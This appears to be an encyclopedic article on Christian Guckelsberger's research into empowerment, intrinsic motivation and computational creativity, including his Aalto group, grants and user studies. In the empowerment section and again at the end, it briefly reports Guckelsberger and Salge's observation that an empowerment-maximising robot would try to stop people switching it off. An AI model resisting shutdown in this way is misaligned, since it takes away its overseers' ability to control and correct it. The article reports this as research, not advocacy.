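In the game studies, empowerment is a useful rule for software. Guckelsberger and Salge went further in their 2016 paper on enactive agents, claiming that empowerment could be a value of the agent's own. They started from two conditions set by Tom Froese, with whom Guckelsberger later worked in Japan, and Tom Ziemke. An agent must produce and maintain its own identity, as a living cell does, and it must be able to detect when it is closer to falling apart and act to prevent this.

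Guckelsberger and Salge argue that a living thing survives only as long as it can act on the world and perceive the effects, because otherwise it can't feed or repair itself. Empowerment measures this ability, and at zero the agent can no longer recover without outside help. An agent that keeps its empowerment above zero therefore also preserves its ability to keep doing so, and they see this circularity as the self-maintenance that the first condition requires. Empowerment also comes in degrees, which in their view meets the second condition. On a narrow bridge in a strong wind, an agent at the edge is more likely to be blown off than one in the middle, so its empowerment is lower there even while it is unharmed, which gives it a reason to move before it falls.

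The main difficulty is that maximising empowerment doesn't make an agent's existence precarious. Someone would have to build a machine that falls apart unless it maintains itself. Most robots don't, and their owners can switch them off for a month without harming them. Another worry is that a value which a designer picks and programs is still the designer's. Guckelsberger and Salge conceded that empowerment isn't truly emergent in this sense, but considered it intrinsic enough because it refers only to the agent's own actions and perceptions.

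They also noted that a robot that maintained its empowerment would try to prevent people from switching it off, because that would reduce its empowerment to zero. In *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, Salge and Polani (2017) considered empowerment as a possible basis for general guidelines that robots should follow.

### Why did the program paint that portrait?

In *Addressing the “Why?” in Computational Creativity* (2017), Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton applied the same reasoning to creative software. They imagined asking The Painting Fool, Colton's own program, why it had painted a portrait in a certain way, assuming it could talk and had to tell the truth. It could answer that reading a newspaper article had put it in a simulated mood. Asked why it read the newspaper, it would have to say that its programmer told it to, and asked why the programmer wanted that,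 it would say that the story behind the picture makes it look more creative. The explanation is then circular, and none of the reasons is the program's own.

A program driven by curiosity doesn't necessarily escape this. Each of the tune-playing robots seeks sounds that are neither too familiar nor too strange, but nothing depends on whether it finds them. Guckelsberger and colleagues argued that the chain of questions can stop only at something that matters to the agent itself, and took a living thing's continued existence as their model. An organism constantly meets disturbances it has no ready answer to, and has to respond in ways that are both new and useful to it. They called this adaptive creativity. It meets the usual definition of creativity as novelty plus value, with value judged from the organism's point of view, and it implies that all living things are creative to some degree.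 People may overlook much of this creativity because their bodies and needs are so different from those of other organisms.

This gives the "why?" a final answer, since a bacterium that finds a new way to avoid a poison is acting for its own sake. But it does little to explain why anyone would paint a portrait. Guckelsberger and colleagues acknowledged this. They guessed that agents that keep moving further away from danger, instead of reacting only when it is close, would develop more complex kinds of creativity, perhaps through contact with others, but they had no experiment to support this. They also accepted that Froese and Ziemke's conditions might be necessary but not sufficient.

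Helliwell (2025), however, argues in *Creativity, Agency, and AI* that the reasons for tying creativity to agency do not require intentional action, with the mental states that usually implies, and that minimal, goal-directed agency is enough. The debate has since turned to agents built from large language models, which did not exist when Guckelsberger wrote these papers. Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) find in *On the Creativity of AI Agents* that researchers still dispute whether such systems are truly creative, and that the answer depends heavily on how creativity is defined and tested.

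## Research on creative AI at Aalto University

At Aalto, Guckelsberger leads the Autotelic Interaction Research (AIR) group, which studies autotelic behaviour in people and machines. Aalto University's *Autotelic Interaction Research* gives play and creativity as examples.

Like Guckelsberger, the group aims to build systems that are creative in their own right and to study how people perceive and use creative AI, such as image and text generators. The work on building creative systems continues his doctoral research. The user studies are newer, and became more pressing once anyone could generate an image from a written description.

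Guckelsberger's *Academic CV* (2025) lists Nadia Ady, who works on artificial curiosity, as the group's postdoctoral researcher. It also lists three doctoral researchers under his supervision: Erik Lintunen, who works on models of intrinsic motivation; Daniel Carter, who works on using such models to describe software users; and Niki Pennanen, who works on how people perceive creative AI.

### Grants

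Three grants, worth about €1.92 million together, account for nearly all the outside research money that Guckelsberger lists.

| Project | Funder | Sum | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-Generation Computational Intrinsic Motivation (NEXT-IM) | Research Council of Finland | €234,510 | September 2022 – August 2025 |
| Social Intrinsic Motivation (SIM) | Jane and Aatos Erkko Foundation | €540,000 | August 2025 – July 2029 |
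| Autotelic Creative Artificial Intelligence (ACAI) | Research Council of Finland | €1.145 million | September 2025 – August 2029 |

The CV lists the same decision number, 349036, for NEXT-IM and SIM. Research.fi's *NEXT-IM*, an entry in Finland's national research database, lists that number for NEXT-IM and confirms the grant amount. Research.fi's *Granted funding* lists SIM under a different funder, the Erkko Foundation, so the CV's number for SIM is almost certainly a copying mistake. The amounts for SIM and ACAI come only from the CV.

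In NEXT-IM, Guckelsberger and Lintunen aimed to define models of intrinsic motivation more carefully, compare them in simulations and test how well they describe human motivation. They also planned new models, which might, for example, help a household robot predict how it could be most useful. Aalto University's *Social Intrinsic Motivation (SIM)* lists Maxence Hussonnois and Marc Monfort as the other members of that project. Its title suggests that Guckelsberger was returning to motivation between agents, which he had earlier explored with coupled empowerment maximisation.

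### Autotelic Creative AI

In the largest project, Guckelsberger and his colleagues want to find out whether AI could be creative in a way that differs from human creativity and doesn't depend on human examples. The project starts from a concern about systems such as ChatGPT and Midjourney, which learn from human work and imitate it. Aalto University's *Autotelic Creative Artificial Intelligence* warns that this may flatten people's creative expression, motivation and skills. In the February 2026 job advertisement, he described the research question as the conditions under which AI might operate as a genuinely creative agent.

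His collaborators are Tom Froese and Takashi Ikegami, whom he had visited in Japan, and Jon McCormack, one of his hosts at Monash. The project also involves artists, who are to make works about good and bad futures with this kind of AI. The grant funds commissions and public exhibitions.

Creativity is usually defined as novelty plus value. A system without human examples can easily produce novelty, as a random number generator does, but it needs a source of value other than a record of what people have liked. In 2017, Guckelsberger proposed an organism's need to stay alive as that source, though this fits simple organisms better than human artists. Exhibitions could show whether visitors value what such a system makes, but if the researchers then adjusted it to please visitors, it would again depend on human taste.

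In 2026, Maija Välimäki and Guckelsberger published a plan for a review of how researchers understand creative autonomy in people, in AI and in work that people and AI do together.

In *Untapped Potential in Self-Optimization of Hopfield Networks* (2025), Natalya Weber, Guckelsberger and Froese argued that a simple neural network meets the conditions for a creative process when it learns from the states it settles into, without human examples. They also examined how learning speed and restart frequency affect its results.

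### Game developers and image generators

Guckelsberger's best-known study of professionals dates from the first wave of public image generators. For *"An Adapt-or-Die Type of Situation"* (2023), Veera Vimpari, Annakaisa Kultima, Perttu Hämäläinen and Guckelsberger interviewed 14 people in the Finnish game industry about how they used text-to-image systems and how those systems could be improved. They also asked about attitudes, how people and AI systems divide the work when they collaborate, and the future of the industry. The paper received an honourable mention, awarded to the top 5% of papers, at CHI PLAY, a research conference on games and players.

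Games have used AI for decades, but Guckelsberger told Aalto University in the interview that even these professionals felt overwhelmed by the pace of development. They agreed that image generators would transform their industry and their own roles, and that they had no choice but to learn and adapt. The title quotes one of them, though Guckelsberger thought the phrase "a bit too dramatic". Many were reluctant to use the systems after the early, conceptual stage of a project. Their main reasons seemed to be ethical, such as companies training the models on other artists' work without paying for it. The professionals described their own roles in very different ways, from "art director for the AI" to "slave to the AI".

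Fourteen interviews can show a range of attitudes but not how common each one is, and the professionals interviewed were reacting to tools that are now several generations old. The study is most useful as a record of what they thought before the technology became an established part of their work.

*Generative AI in Game Development* (Ternar, Denisova and colleagues, 2025) reviews ten interview-based and other qualitative studies from 2020 to 2025 that met its criteria, including the Finnish one. It covers only how developers use publicly available generative AI tools while making a game, so it excludes research prototypes and characters that generate their dialogue during play. Guckelsberger is the last of the five authors, and the paper appeared at CHI 2026, the main conference on human-computer interaction.

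Ternar and colleagues used meta-ethnography, which compares interpretations instead of adding up numbers. Suppose an artist tells an interviewer that she only uses a generator for early sketches. The interviewer's team labels this "ethical reluctance", while another team hears something similar from a different artist and labels it "protecting the craft". A meta-ethnographer goes back to what the two artists said, asks whether the labels mean the same thing, and may propose a broader idea that covers both. The researchers identified nine overarching themes this way and assessed the quality of each study with a standard checklist.

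Kultima, Guckelsberger and their co-authors found that only six of the ten studies in their synthesis related their results to earlier empirical research on game development. The earliest studies had little research to refer to, but some later ones also left out this comparison. This makes it hard for studios and policymakers to tell whether a finding applies generally or only to the small group interviewed. A synthesis helps with this problem, but it is limited by gaps in the studies it covers. Kultima and Guckelsberger had also written one of the ten studies.

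Ternar and colleagues also cite figures from Steam, a large online game shop that requires developers to disclose AI-generated content. At least 7% of all games on Steam disclosed some use of AI, up from about 1% a year earlier, and around 60% of the disclosed uses involved visual assets. The true share is probably higher, because not everyone discloses. Generated images therefore reached finished games despite the reluctance that the Finnish professionals expressed in 2023, although the Steam developers may be quite different people.

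Guckelsberger also continued to build AI for games. *Predicting Game Engagement and Difficulty Using AI Players* (2021), by Shaghayegh Roohi, Guckelsberger and colleagues, took up the idea from his doctorate that programs could stand in for human testers. Another paper, on writing quests for role-playing games with GPT language models, received an honourable mention in September 2026.

### Judging a robot by watching it draw

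The review *Embodiment and Computational Creativity* (2021) raised the possibility that a system's body, as well as what it makes, affects how creative people think it is. If so, a fair comparison between a robot and a program on a screen, or between either of them and a human artist, would have to account for differences in embodiment.

To study this, the researchers behind *How Does Embodiment Affect the Human Perception of Computational Creativity?* (2022) separated three things that a viewer might see:

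- the finished work
- the work as it takes shape
- the machine while it produces the work

Someone who sees only a finished drawing has to guess how it was made. If people who watch the lines appear rate the drawing higher than people who see only the result, seeing the process affects the rating. If the rating rises again when the robot is in view, seeing the maker also affects it.

Pennanen, Linkola and colleagues (2025) carried out this plan in two laboratory experiments. They combined the three levels of evidence with two robots of different shapes, giving six conditions. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Can artificial intelligence truly be creative?*, 90 people took part, and one of the robots was a sleek arm. As Aalto University's *Is AI truly creative?* explains, the researchers had commissioned drawings from an artist and programmed the robots to reproduce them.

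The more of the creative act people saw, the more creative they judged it to be. The robot's shape made no significant difference.

Because the drawings were a human artist's, the higher ratings can't reflect creativity in the robots that viewers gradually discovered. People gave the robots credit for visible activity. A company could therefore make a product seem more creative by showing an animation of it at work, without changing what it can do. The result also complicates the argument in Guckelsberger's doctoral thesis that extrinsic motivation limits how creative software seems, since people rated a robot with no motivation of its own as more creative simply because they could watch it. His argument about how creative software really is doesn't depend on this result, but anyone who tests it by asking an audience will need to control carefully what the audience sees.

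*Making the Making Visible* (2026), by Pennanen, Robin Welsch and Guckelsberger, examines how evidence of the process and differences between individual viewers affect judgements of text-to-image AI. The result from the drawing robot may not carry over unchanged, because an image generator has no arm to watch. In another 2026 paper, Pennanen, Pyry Kanerva and Guckelsberger studied how prompting and editing shape a writer's feeling that an AI-assisted text is their own.

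### What does it mean to feel competent?

Guckelsberger's work in NEXT-IM also extended to psychology. According to self-determination theory, probably the most influential account of intrinsic motivation, people have basic psychological needs for autonomy, competence and relatedness to others. Competence is roughly the feeling of being effective at what one does. Psychologists usually describe it in words, which can be interpreted in several ways.

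In *Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence via Computational Intrinsic Motivation* (2025), Lintunen, Ady, Sebastian Deterding and Guckelsberger worked with four of these meanings. A child who bangs on a piano and enjoys the noise experiences effectance, the sense that her actions have effects. Later she may enjoy using a skill she has practised, performing a piece well, or noticing that she plays better than last month. The theory treats all four as a single need, but a person can experience one without another. For example, a concert pianist who plays an easy piece perfectly performs well but hardly improves.

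Lintunen and his colleagues matched each meaning with existing formulas from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from rewards. A formula has to specify what is rewarded, which a verbal description can leave open. The pianist's easy piece earns a high reward if the formula measures the quality of the performance, but almost nothing if it measures improvement. To calculate improvement, the program also needs a record of how well it did before, and the researchers found that the formulas revealed preconditions like this that the theory had not made explicit. Effectance is close to what empowerment measures, although empowerment concerns the effects an agent could have, not those it has just noticed.

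Deterding, Guckelsberger, Lintunen and Ady applied the same approach to a narrower idea, optimal challenge, in *Advancing Self-Determination Theory via computational modelling* (2025). Optimal challenge is the claim that people are most motivated by tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard. Calculating the right difficulty requires a more precise definition. In an invented example, a chess player has won half her games against her brother for years, while her share of wins against a stronger club player has risen from 10% to 30% in a month. She should prefer to play her brother if the right difficulty means an even chance of winning, but the club player if it means the fastest improvement.

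This matters outside psychology because game designers and makers of learning software use the theory to decide how hard a task should be. A formula can distinguish the two readings, but finding out which is right, or whether it varies from person to person, takes experiments with people. Lintunen and his colleagues called for experiments in both humans and machines.

### Public views and ethics committees

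Guckelsberger set out his views on creative AI most fully in the interview with Aalto University, apparently in the first half of 2023, since he calls the game-industry paper "recently submitted". He saw an urgent need to settle whether and how artists should be credited and paid when companies train models on their work, and who owns the copyright in what the models produce. He wanted quick and transparent legislation on both questions before anything else.

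He expected that once such rules existed, creative AI would become one more tool for many professionals and would lower costs, especially in applied art. He also expected later systems to need less involvement from artists, and he did not think everyone would necessarily benefit. AI could supply skills that a small team lacks, but could also make people more dependent on the technology and the companies that provide it.

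For these reasons he argued that professional creatives should help regulate and develop the systems. In his view, policymakers need to know which parts of their work these professionals find most meaningful, so that those parts can be kept free of AI, and social media is too noisy to show this reliably. He proposed studies that follow professionals over time, and wanted universities to train and modify models themselves instead of relying on whatever industry offers. He also proposed asking "what kind of creative AI is best for us" instead of the old question of whether AI can be creative.

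His position is moderate and more specific about artists' rights than about the longer term. His evidence supports some parts of it better than others. The Finnish interviews showed that professionals were troubled by the use of work as training data without payment, but they could not show that legislation would solve the problem. Dependence on providers was a prediction.

One of Guckelsberger's two roles in research ethics is on FCAI's Ethics Advisory Board, which he has been a member of since 2024. According to FCAI, the board helps research projects think through ethical, social and legal questions on request, but does not carry out formal ethical reviews.

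In 2025 he joined a working group of the Finnish National Board on Research Integrity (TENK), the body that issues Finland's guidelines on research conduct. The eleven-member group drafted *Artificial Intelligence in Research*, which the board approved in April 2026 and published in June. TENK recommends that researchers disclose any use of AI that substantially influences their results, check what the AI produces, and never list it as an author. Researchers keep full responsibility for their work and may choose not to use AI. Those who develop AI should try to anticipate its long-term effects on society and the environment from the start of a project. The group wrote the text collectively, so we can't tell from it what Guckelsberger argued for.

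His research on self-directed AI also raises a question about the risks of systems that set their own goals. In 2025 he took part in a panel at the Workshop on Intrinsically Motivated, Open-Ended Learning (IMOL) titled "Intrinsic Motivation and Open-Endedness: The Future of AI! The future of AI?" The title alone doesn't show what position any panelist took. In the abstract of his own talk at the workshop, Guckelsberger proposed using conceptual analysis, formal theory and simulation to study how creativity and open-ended learning are related, and did not discuss risk. He and Salge had touched on the subject in 2016, when they remarked on robots that resist being switched off.
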